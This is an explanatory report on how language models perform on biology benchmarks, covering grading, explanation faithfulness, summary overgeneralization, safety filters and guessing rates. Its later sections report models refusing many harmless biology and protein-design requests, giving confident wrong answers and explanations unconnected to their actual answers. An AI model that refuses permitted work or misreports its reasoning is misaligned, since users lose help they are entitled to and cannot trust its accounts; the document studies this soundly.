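In one LifeSciBench task, the model plans how to join three pieces of DNA so that a cell will make NDC80, a protein involved in cell division, with a label attached. The pieces are the gene for NDC80, a short linker and the gene for the label. An enzyme leaves four unpaired letters at the end of each piece, and two pieces join if their letters match. The four letters at each junction must be the last two of one piece and the first two of the next. The NDC80 piece ends in AA and the linker starts with GC, so the first junction is AAGC. The linker ends in AG and the label starts with GC, so the second is AGGC.

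That part is easy to do by hand. The model also has to write out the correct sequences for six primers, the short pieces of DNA that start the copying of each fragment, sometimes on the opposite strand. One wrong letter can make an answer useless in the lab, even if it explains the method perfectly.

Sequences and chemical structures were among the weakest areas for every model in the test. GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of the criteria about them, and Grok 4.3 met 18.0%. GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms and 7.9 points higher on those about designing experiments, but only 0.1 points higher on those that required constructing something.

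Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 overall but had the single best score on 214 of the 750 tasks, often difficult ones that required sequences or other exact outputs. Someone who needs a sequence may therefore benefit from asking a second model. Mistakes in sequences are also easier to catch than bad judgment, because software can simulate whether the pieces would join.

### Professional judgment

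OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) dates the test to June 17. Models could browse the web but had only one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions.

| Model | Average share of rubric points | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

All five models have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) covers a later version of the top-scoring model, so the best models would probably score above 36.1% now.

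One task that requires judgment concerns a possible Alzheimer's treatment. People with a less active form of the protein PILRA seem to have a lower risk of the disease, so a company might want an antibody that blocks PILRA. One such antibody doesn't recognize mouse PILRA, so researchers tested it in mice that lacked a normal immune system and carried human microglia, the brain's immune cells. In these mice, the antibody had the same benefits as removing the PILRA gene from the microglia, including less brain inflammation. The task is to decide whether this is enough evidence to support the antibody and to identify the main limitations.

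The expected answer is no. PILRA also restrains inflammation elsewhere in the body, so blocking it there could cause harm that can't be seen in these mice. Antibody that binds PILRA outside the brain is also unavailable inside it.

The rubric has 11 criteria worth 72 points. Concluding that the evidence is insufficient earns only 5 points, while 45 depend on considering the immune system outside the brain, which the question never mentions. An answer that reached the right conclusion and covered every limitation inside the brain would get 27 points, or 38%, and fail. A model might well be able to describe what PILRA does in blood cells but leave it out of its answer. Reilly and colleagues saw something similar in LabBench, where a one-sentence hint corrected five decisions.

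The Alzheimer's question belongs to a category in which GPT-Rosalind did comparatively well. The model averaged 71% of the points on tasks that connect laboratory evidence to patients, and 72% on the small group of tasks about explaining findings to a particular audience. Two other categories, data analysis and design, made up 61% of the hardest tasks, which even the best model passed less than a fifth of the time.

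Every model failed 171 of the 750 tasks (22.8%) on every attempt. At least one model passed each of the other 579 (77%) at least once, a share about twice GPT-Rosalind's pass rate. As in BABE, success on a large middle group of questions depends on the model and the attempt.

Many of the failed answers were partly right. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but earned at least half the points. Liu and colleagues suggest that such answers miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence, leave a calculation incomplete, or reason without reaching a usable decision. For a novice, an answer like this may be more dangerous than an obviously bad one, because most of it is true.

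### Long analyses of messy data

An analysis with many steps can go wrong early and still produce a neat result. Suppose researchers measure a gene's activity in 40 patients and 40 healthy people, and the gene is equally active in both groups. They process the samples in two batches, and a difference in the chemicals makes every reading in the first batch 60 and every reading in the second 50. The first batch contains 30 of the patients but only 10 of the healthy people. The average is then

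(30 × 60 + 10 × 50)/40 = 57.5

for the patients and 52.5 for the healthy people. A standard test would report a clear difference, although the only real difference is between the batches. Comparing patients with healthy people within each batch shows this immediately, but the model has to think of doing so.

OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of such decisions, including whether a pattern reflects biology or noise and whether the data can answer the question. The best score at the test's release in June 2026 was 31.5%. With 129 problems, the standard error is about 4 points, so that score is hardly distinguishable from the 28.7% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached at its highest effort setting. The models often noticed warning signs in the data but did not act on them.

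Anthropic's BioMysteryBench uses real data instead. AgentWiki's *Anthropic BioMysteryBench* describes it as a set of difficult data-analysis problems that typically require expert-level reasoning. The test separates problems that human experts solved from those they did not, which makes failures easier to interpret. When a model fails a problem that experts solved, it has missed something, because the data contain enough information. Problems the experts didn't solve may be unusually hard or have insufficient data. Solving one of these would be impressive, but the answer key has to come from something other than the experts' analysis, such as a record of what someone did to the samples, as in CellChain's signaling questions.

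BixBench3 extends an older test, BixBench, in which agents write code to explore biological data. Liu and colleagues say leading models have mostly saturated the original. The new version has tasks on the scale of a whole research study, so an agent must make many more decisions before reaching an answer.

### Is the biology the problem?

Part of the problem is strict grading. Another LifeSciBench task asks for a critical review of a liver disease study. The researchers estimated the age of liver tissue from chemical marks on its DNA and concluded that diseased livers age faster. They used a method developed for blood and several unsuitable data-processing steps. The rubric has 11 criteria worth 68 points. Ten points are for recommending a particular software method for filtering out bad measurements, and 12 are for stating that the researchers should have checked a certain column in the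 measuring chip's documentation.

An answer that met the other nine criteria would earn 46 points, or 67.6%, and fail, though the liver researchers would probably still find it useful. Rubrics also give no credit for a refusal, even when the model could have answered correctly. Automated grading adds some uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had experts regrade a sample of answers but give no figures for how well the two sets of grades agreed.

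The pass mark can't explain all of these failures, though. GPT-Rosalind earned an average of 57.6% of the points for what the specialists wanted, and that figure doesn't depend on the pass mark. On GeneBench-Pro, the best model missed two-thirds of the problems. Grading is even less likely to explain those failures, because the benchmark's designers simulated the data and therefore know the correct results.

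BABE's answer key may be too narrow. For the question about joining RNA, it accepts only RTCB, but Trl1, one of the other two enzymes, also joins ends of this type in yeast, through several steps. The instructions are to disregard both the species and the complexity of the reaction, which removes the most obvious reasons to reject Trl1. Trl1 does leave an extra phosphate at the joint that another enzyme has to remove, which is still a reason to prefer RTCB. A model that chose Trl1 would get no credit despite getting most of the reasoning right.

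Some failures come from too little reasoning, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10 points higher on BABE when it reasoned before answering. But more reasoning does not fix all of them, as GPT-5.1 still missed nearly half of the marks at a high effort setting.

How a model uses the time may matter more. Zhou and colleagues compared the written reasoning of the two best and two worst models. The best spent more of their steps working through the problem and continued to do so until the end, while the worst kept going back over earlier thoughts without making progress. This doesn't prove that rethinking causes mistakes, because getting stuck could also lead a model to rethink more.

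A weak grasp of biology also contributes to the errors, although missing knowledge of facts is seldom the best explanation. The same generation of models does very well on recall questions, and most of the facts needed for the Alzheimer's task are in the published literature, which the models could search. They often fail to identify which fact matters in a particular case. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 was largest on criteria about mechanisms, experimental design and criticism, which suggests that specialization can improve this.

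The models' difficulty with raw measurements in CellChain could be a more basic weakness. Without the clues about processes or past sensitivity, no model did clearly better than guessing, even those that score above 85% on ordinary biology questions. We would need to know how well a biologist or a specialized statistical program could do with the same measurements to tell whether the fault lies with the models or the data.

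Most of these tests lack human scores. Zhou, Xia and Liu and their colleagues report none. LifeSciBench's 453 expert reviewers didn't take the test, though 98% of their ratings agreed that the tasks were realistic. A specialist who hadn't written the rubric might also overlook the immune system outside the brain or fail to name the right column. Human experts scored only about 22% on the difficult virology questions discussed earlier, so a model that passes 36% of a hard test could be worse than a specialist, about as good, or better.

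## Is the explanation sound when the answer is right?

People who can't check a model's answer directly may judge it by its explanation. That works only if sound explanations and right answers go together, and in the studies that graded both, they often didn't. The most detailed evidence comes from hard questions about how cells respond to drugs and altered genes, so it doesn't show how often models explain textbook biology badly.

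### Three properties of an explanation

An explanation can be biologically accurate, logically support its conclusion, and reflect how the model reached its answer. It can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose a user asks what color a black mouse's coat would be if researchers knocked out (disabled) its tyrosinase gene. The correct answer is white, because pigment cells need the enzyme tyrosinase to make melanin, the pigment in hair.

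| Explanation for "white" | Is the biology true? | Do the steps support the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Without tyrosinase, pigment cells never reach the skin, so the hair has no pigment. | No | Yes |
| Tyrosinase contains copper and melanin colors hair, so the coat is white. | Yes | No |
| Without tyrosinase, the pigment cells are there but can't make melanin, so the hair is white. | Yes | Yes |

The explanation that pigment cells never reach the skin describes the wrong pathway. Pigment cells fail to reach the skin in mice with certain mutations in a different gene, Kit, and those mice can also be white. A student who believed the explanation would predict the coat color correctly but would wrongly expect to find no pigment cells in the skin.

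The table does not show whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, because nobody can tell that from the text alone. Albino mice are a standard example in genetics, so a model could produce "white" from memory and add a correct explanation that played no part in the choice. To test this, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

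### Pathway questions

*BioMaze* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 5,100 questions about pathways, the chains of interactions through which one molecule affects another. Language models wrote the questions from more than 6,000 research papers. A question passed the first check only if a model with access to the paper answered it correctly five times out of five. Human experts then rejected about 60% of the questions that passed.

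On true-or-false questions, GPT-3.5 and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B scored between 51% and 66%, depending on the category, when they reasoned step by step. With scores this low, a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. A model that knows the answers to 20% of the questions, guesses the rest and explains every answer will score 60%, and two-thirds of its right answers will be lucky guesses.

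The models had particular trouble when an experiment had already altered the system, for example by removing a gene. On open-ended questions, GPT-3.5 got 67% right under natural conditions and 43% under altered ones. The gap shrank to 7 points when the prompt included two worked examples. Larger models, including GPT-4, did better overall but still did worse under altered conditions than natural ones.

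With the help of a biology PhD student, Zhao and colleagues classified 200 of the failed answers. In step-by-step answers, the most common fault was identifying the right pathway but misjudging what happens in it. Models also left out important steps. One question asked whether a protein called BAMBI helps or hinders the cell division that Wnt, a signaling pathway, promotes. The model correctly wrote that BAMBI blocks signals from TGF-beta and related molecules, but concluded from this that it must block Wnt too, which doesn't follow. BAMBI actually strengthens Wnt's effect.

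Because this analysis covered only failed answers, it can't show how often a right answer has a bad explanation.

### Grading the reason as well as the answer

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) graded both the answer and the explanation. In its benchmark, PertReasonQA, a model predicts whether a gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays the same after researchers treat a certain type of cell with a drug or alter another gene. The model also has to list the links that connect the treatment to the gene. In one example, alogliptin (a diabetes drug) inhibits DPP4, DPP4 activates TGFB1, TGFB1 activates TP53, and TP53 regulates ARHGEF19, the gene in question.

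An explanation counts as correct if its links form a connected path and include at least half of those in a reference chain. In the alogliptin example, a model that Kim and colleagues had trained for the task correctly predicted "unchanged" both with and without the chain in its prompt. Without the chain, though, its explanation changed the last link from "regulates" to "activates".

Two general models were tested on a subset of 1,991 questions. Accuracy is averaged over the three possible outcomes, so blind guessing would score 33%.

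| Model | Candidate chains in the prompt | Accuracy | Reference links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 40.5% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 43.7% | 82.3% |

Giving the models the chains made their explanations look far better but did not improve their answers. The models apparently copied the links without being able to work out what they meant for the gene. The chains may also be part of the problem, since they did not always point to the experimental result.

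Without the chains, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 22.5% of the links on average. At most 45% of its explanations can therefore have recovered the required half of the links, so more than half failed. These figures don't show how many of the failed explanations came with right answers.

Kim and colleagues reported that, without supplied chains, 42% of responses from their own model, PertReasonLM, combined a right answer with a wrong reason. Its accuracy was about 70%, so roughly six in ten of its right answers had a wrong reason. With chains supplied, this combination fell below 1%, but 28% of responses had a correct reason and a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B, the small open model that PertReasonLM was built from, the figure was 53%.

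A "wrong" reason in this test is one that differs from the reference, and the references are themselves uncertain. To build them, Kim and colleagues searched databases of known interactions and, when a gene's activity had changed, kept only chains that predict the observed direction. They counted each activating link as +1 and each inhibiting link as −1 and multiplied. If a drug inhibits protein A, A activates B, and B inhibits gene C, the product is

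(−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1

so the chain predicts that C will become more active. A large network may contain several chains with the same product, and a model that names a different one may get no credit even if it is the one that operates in the cell. When a biology expert compared 160 references with the literature, 58% were supported, 39% were uncertain and 3% were unsupported. Only 26% had evidence for every required link.

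In a separate check that depended less on the references, Kim and colleagues used fixed rules to score the biological support for explanations of 160 questions, with the source of each explanation hidden. PertReasonLM scored 0.87 out of 1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.77, even though it got most answers on the benchmark wrong. They also included deliberately corrupted explanations, which received a perfect score for coherence but 0.05 for biological support, so checking coherence alone would not have caught them.

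### What actually decided the answer

Explanations can also leave out what the model's answer depended on. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026), by researchers in Montreal, found that models gave plausible explanations of how cells would respond to a treatment but often predicted the response less well than a simple rule based only on how often each gene changes across experiments. If a gene changes in 70% of experiments, a rule that always predicts a change will be right 70% of the time, but it can't identify which treatments are the exceptions. When the researchers looked at one gene at a time, the models did no better than chance.

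They concluded that the models relied on each gene's general tendency to respond. If so, the drug-specific pathway in a model's explanation had little influence on its prediction.

CellChain tests this more directly by swapping drug histories. When Xia and colleagues matched each cell line with its own past drug sensitivity, the models' accuracy was on average 13 percentage points higher than when the two lines' histories were swapped. GPT-OSS-20B seemed to choose by those histories alone. If it had justified a choice with the new gene measurements, the explanation would have been misleading even if all the biology in it was true.

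Medicine may have the same problem. In *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey of reasoning models in research, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) cite a diagnostic model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. If both figures refer to the same cases, the model gave a right answer with faulty logic in at least 63% of them. Ferdinan and colleagues recommend checking the written reasoning, which can catch such faults. They also say this check turns a model into an "explainable and interpretable inference engine", but that is true only if the model's answer depends on what it wrote.

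Written reasoning can affect a model's answer. In 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, it improved answers to math problems when it came before the answer but not when it came after. These results don't show whether the reasoning affected any particular answer.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

An explanation of a study can get the biology right and still overstate the findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was in the present tense, recommended an action, or described a whole category without specifying how many of its members were covered.

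One paper reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two different doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group but left out the doses, the duration and the placebo comparison.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

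| Model | Asked only for a summary | Also told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across all the models and abstracts, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as making such conclusions about twice as likely, but doubling the odds does not double the probability. ChatGPT-4o's probability of a broad conclusion rose from 65% to 80%, an increase of less than a quarter, while its odds rose by a factor of 2.2.

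DeepSeek's increase of 41 summaries is too large to be due to chance, but Claude's decrease of 7 could easily be. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in a prompt may make it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They did not test this idea. They also tried only one request for accuracy, so a different wording might work better.

The counts also mix serious changes with mild ones. For the four older models in the study, the number of summaries that went beyond their abstracts equaled the number that switched from past to present tense under every prompt. Some of those switches came with a much broader claim, but others did little more than replace "was associated" with "is associated".

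For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those from NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists write for doctors. Other human writers might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these specialists did. Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether summaries went beyond the text, not whether the broader claims were false.

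Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the leading models of late 2026. A smaller study, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), found that in some fields a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. A chatbot that can't open the full article may therefore sound too certain. The study covered only one model and one publisher.

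### What a lay reader needs

Missing qualifications probably do more harm to lay readers than to scientists. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees one-sentence research findings. Some were unqualified, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or included words such as "might". Laypeople judged the unqualified findings more credible and applicable to more people than most scientists did.

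ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. Peters and colleagues used the ordinary web apps with default settings, so the results are relevant to everyday use. But the models rated sentences that other people had written, which doesn't show how they would summarize a paper themselves. The "laypeople" could have a bachelor's degree in any subject, so some may have known a good deal of biology.

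Lay readers need to know how certain a finding is and what limits the evidence has, and a summary can include both in familiar words. One abstract in the summary study reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 kept the technical term but changed "did not" to "does not", which made the claim broader but no easier to read. A better version would be: "In this study, people did not have clearly more early heartbeats when they drank caffeinated coffee than when they avoided caffeine. The study may have been too small to detect a slight increase."

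Models don't reliably write this way unless asked. The broad conclusions were common when the prompt only asked for a summary, and GPT-4 rarely earned Ackerman's points for depth or readability until he asked for detail. Some tests also give models no credit for caution. BioMaze counts an answer as a failure if it says the effect is uncertain, just as it does a confident mistake. That makes sense when research has settled the question, but a novice would usually be better off with an uncertain answer than a confident mistake.

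There is little direct evidence from biology students or lay readers. Ratings of single sentences don't show whether someone can follow a whole explanation, notice a false step or apply the explanation to a new case. Researchers could test this by giving people either the true or the false account of the white mouse and then asking whether its skin contains pigment cells. Both accounts lead to the right coat color, but only people who read the true one or noticed the error in the false one should answer the question about pigment cells correctly.

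## When do models refuse, and when do they guess?

A model can fail a user by refusing a harmless question it could have answered, or by guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Most models tested in 2026 answered nearly all harmless biology questions, but several of Anthropic's refused between a tenth and a quarter of them. Models differ even more in how often they guess. Some leading models give a wrong answer at least half the time when they don't know a fact, while others rarely do.

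### Why developers filter biology questions

Developers call knowledge dual-use when it can help to treat a disease but can also help to cause one. Anthropic gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that no other source offers.

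A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. Models are trained to recognize some requests as harmful and refuse them. Because the model composes the reply, it can also answer the safe part of a question or reply with a question about the user's purpose. A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. It can block a question that the main model would have answered correctly and safely, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacked the answer or that the question was dangerous.

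Most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless, because dangerous ones are rare. For illustration, suppose 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of these but also 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic also adds a safety margin, so its filter blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. When Fable 5 launched, the margin was so wide that the filter blocked almost all biology. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that the filter learns from and retrained it. Blocks on biology requests then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the company expects the biggest improvement on educational and everyday health questions. We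 can't work out from this reduction what share of harmless questions the filter still blocks, but Anthropic acknowledges that it will block some.

### When a weaker model answers

In the Claude app, a blocked request to Fable 5 usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, fallbacks affect a large fraction of questions in areas such as virology, toxicology and drug design. Someone who chose Fable 5 for its test scores may therefore get weaker answers than those scores suggest.

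The switch can also affect questions the filter would have allowed, because the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. One blocked question about a virus can send the next ten questions, about plant cells, to the weaker model. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that comes with a harmless question can cause a fallback.

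How much the user loses depends on the gap between the two models, which may be small for many questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports in *BioMysteryBench* (2026) that Opus 5 scored 79% on difficult problems in biological data analysis, within 2 points of the top score on the leaderboard.

Unless API developers set up a fallback, a blocked request ends without an answer. A researcher who tests Fable 5 through the API without a fallback could therefore record a failure on a question that Opus 5 would have answered for an app user.

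### How often models refuse harmless questions

The broadest measurement comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which includes 144 harmless questions that a model should always answer. Specialists with PhDs wrote them in tones ranging from casual to academic. The researchers put each question to 52 models ten times, using close to plain prompts with no worked examples, tools or request for a chain of thought. Three other models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, but not whether it was correct. Replies that made only general remarks on the topic counted as refusals, but answers with warnings did not.

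Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and several other Claude models answered between 86% and 89%. The two strictest models refused mostly on topics close to the risk boundary, such as general virology or biosafety. Ten of the 24 topics in this part of the benchmark were close to that boundary, a much larger share than in most people's questions. A user who asks about photosynthesis or inheritance would probably get far fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

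A model can be strict about dangerous requests and still answer nearly all harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had become much stricter about dangerous requests, but its answer rate on harmless questions had changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. In a later comparison in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refused dangerous requests more often than most other models and still answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the others.

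Models refuse requests for professional work more often. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design. Forty-seven of their prompts concerned human proteins with no link to biosecurity. One asked for a protein that would attach tightly to EGFR, a receptor that some cancer drugs target. A short system prompt told each model that it was a computational biology research assistant. Thirteen models refused at most 6% of these requests, but others refused most of them.

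| Model | Harmless questions refused (BioTIER) | Harmless protein-design requests refused (RefusalBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% at most | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% at most | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% at most | 3.8% |

Kimi K2.6's two results differ so much that the type of request may not fully explain the gap. The studies also treated missing answers differently. When a reply was empty, Marshall and colleagues graded the model's written reasoning if they could recover it. Weidener and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a platform's filter had blocked it.

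The Claude models' refusals depended strongly on the task. Across the four models, they refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of harmless human proteins and 84% of requests to design an enzyme based on such proteins. Weidener and colleagues consider all these refusals excessive, but some may not be mistakes by Anthropic's standards, since the company now lists molecular design as dual-use regardless of the protein.

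A filter probably produced most of these refusals. Across the whole benchmark, 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy, in a few standard wordings. If the models had judged each case individually, the reasons would probably have varied more.

A newer version can be less willing to help than older ones. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused about a third of the harmless protein requests, while Opus 4.7 refused more than three-quarters.

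### A question about patient samples

The same thing seems to have happened between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In September 2026, microbial genomics researcher Bede Constantinides and molecular biologist Joshua Quick compared the two with four open-weight models in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im).

Their question was about preparing clinical samples. A patient sample contains far more human DNA than microbial DNA, so laboratories can add a soap-like plant compound that bursts the human cells and an enzyme that destroys the DNA they release. Quick asked how the compound acts on human cell membranes and why the method works best with a lot of salt. The models could search for and read articles.

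Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered at high effort, and Quick gave it 75%. The open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%. The two scores of 85% came from models at maximum effort, and no open-weight model running at high effort beat Opus 5.

This comparison used a single question, written and judged by the same person, so it can't show which model is best or how often Opus 5.5 refuses. A second attempt might have ended differently. Constantinides recalls that an earlier Opus model refused to explain DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. The comparison does show that a stronger model can refuse a question that a weaker one answers. Anthropic told users, in a notice that Constantinides quotes, that Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards because it is more capable.

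Anthropic responded to complaints from scientists with its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive toward biology. Students and the public are still subject to the general filter.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers. The models have no web search or other tools. The guess rate is

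i/(i + p + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p is the number that are correct but not at the right level of detail, and a is the number of questions the model did not answer. Correct answers don't enter the formula.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' October article on Gemini 4 Carbon reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company's results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

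To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and responds to the other 40 with either a guess or "I don't know."

| Model | Guess rate | Wrong answers | Questions it admits it can't answer | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 24 | about 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 4 | about 36 | 7% |
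| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2 | about 38 | 3% |

A guess rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. But someone who asked GPT-6.2 Astra these questions would get about 24 wrong answers mixed in with the 60 right ones, compared with about 2 wrong ones from Gemini 4 Argon.

In reality the models don't all know the same amount, and the ones that know the most can also give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the results page, 68%. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its guess rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54. If x is its percentage of right answers, then

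x − 0.11(100 − x) = 54

so x is about 59, and about 5% of its answers were wrong. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones.

The rate can change a lot between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy.

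Companies' own figures can look very different. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Neither figure necessarily contradicts the 51%. A model that answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and answers "I don't know" to 2 has a guess rate of 50%, even though only 2% of all its replies are wrong. OpenAI may also have used easier questions.

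### Do these rates apply to biology?

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, ranging from law and business to software, and biology falls under two of its six broad fields, health and science. The published scores for each field combine knowledge with guessing and only show how models compare with one another, so they don't give a guess rate for biology. The overall ranking may not hold for biology either, since in 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall net score but Grok 4 led in both health and science.

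The questions are also much harder than most of what a novice would ask, because Jackson and colleagues wanted facts that only an expert would know. A high guess rate produces fewer wrong answers on easier questions. If a model answers 95 of 100 textbook questions correctly, a guess rate of 59% on the other five adds only about three wrong answers.

The test's prompt discourages guessing by stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. With a plain prompt, which lacks this advice, models would probably guess more often, at least when they can't look up the answer.

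The closest evidence from biology comes from Vals AI, which had a model read the final messages of failed attempts at BioMysteryBench. The tested models overwhelmingly gave confident wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's models were more likely than others to remain uncertain, which is surprising given their high guess rates on AA-Omniscience. But the tasks are very different. In BioMysteryBench, a model analyzes data for up to four hours, and it may be more confident in a conclusion it has worked out than in a fact it only partly recalls. The comparison also relies on an OpenAI model's classification of the failures.

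Models may guess partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes guessing to tests that penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". On a multiple-choice test scored this way, even blind guessing earns more points on average than saying "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

### How refusals change a score

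Refusals complicate both kinds of measurement because evaluators must choose how to score them. Vals AI counts a task as failed if a biology filter blocks it. SecureBio left refused questions out of its virology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. AA-Omniscience counts both refusals and admissions of ignorance as unanswered questions.

Suppose a model receives 100 biology questions. It answers 72 correctly and 14 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to 4. A filter blocks the other 10.

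| Treatment of the 10 blocked questions | Accuracy | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as unanswered | 72/100 = 72% | 14/28 = 50% |
| Left out | 72/90 = 80% | 14/18 = 78% |

Counting the blocked questions makes the model look less able and more cautious, although the filter, not the model, withheld those answers. Excluding these questions better shows what the model knows, unless they were harder than the rest. For a user who faces the same filter, 72% is more realistic.

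Artificial Analysis tested Claude models with fallback switched on, so a weaker model may have answered some of the questions. This setup is closer to what app users get, but the score is for the two models combined.

In Vals AI's BioMysteryBench results for November 5, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth. Only 5 of 270 attempts separated them, so a filter that blocked a handful of tasks could have decided their order.

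## How well do non-experts do when they ask the questions themselves?

People with little biology training answer hard biology questions much better with chat models than with web searches alone, but often worse than the same models do on their own. The main evidence is a February 2026 study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. In a larger trial on medical advice, the models didn't help people. Comparing the two studies shows some of the ways users miss good answers that the models can give.

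### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than with only the internet.

Ten of the participants had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and communications, although two had studied computing. Over two months, they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Each usually did one long task, and the researchers randomly chose who could use models.

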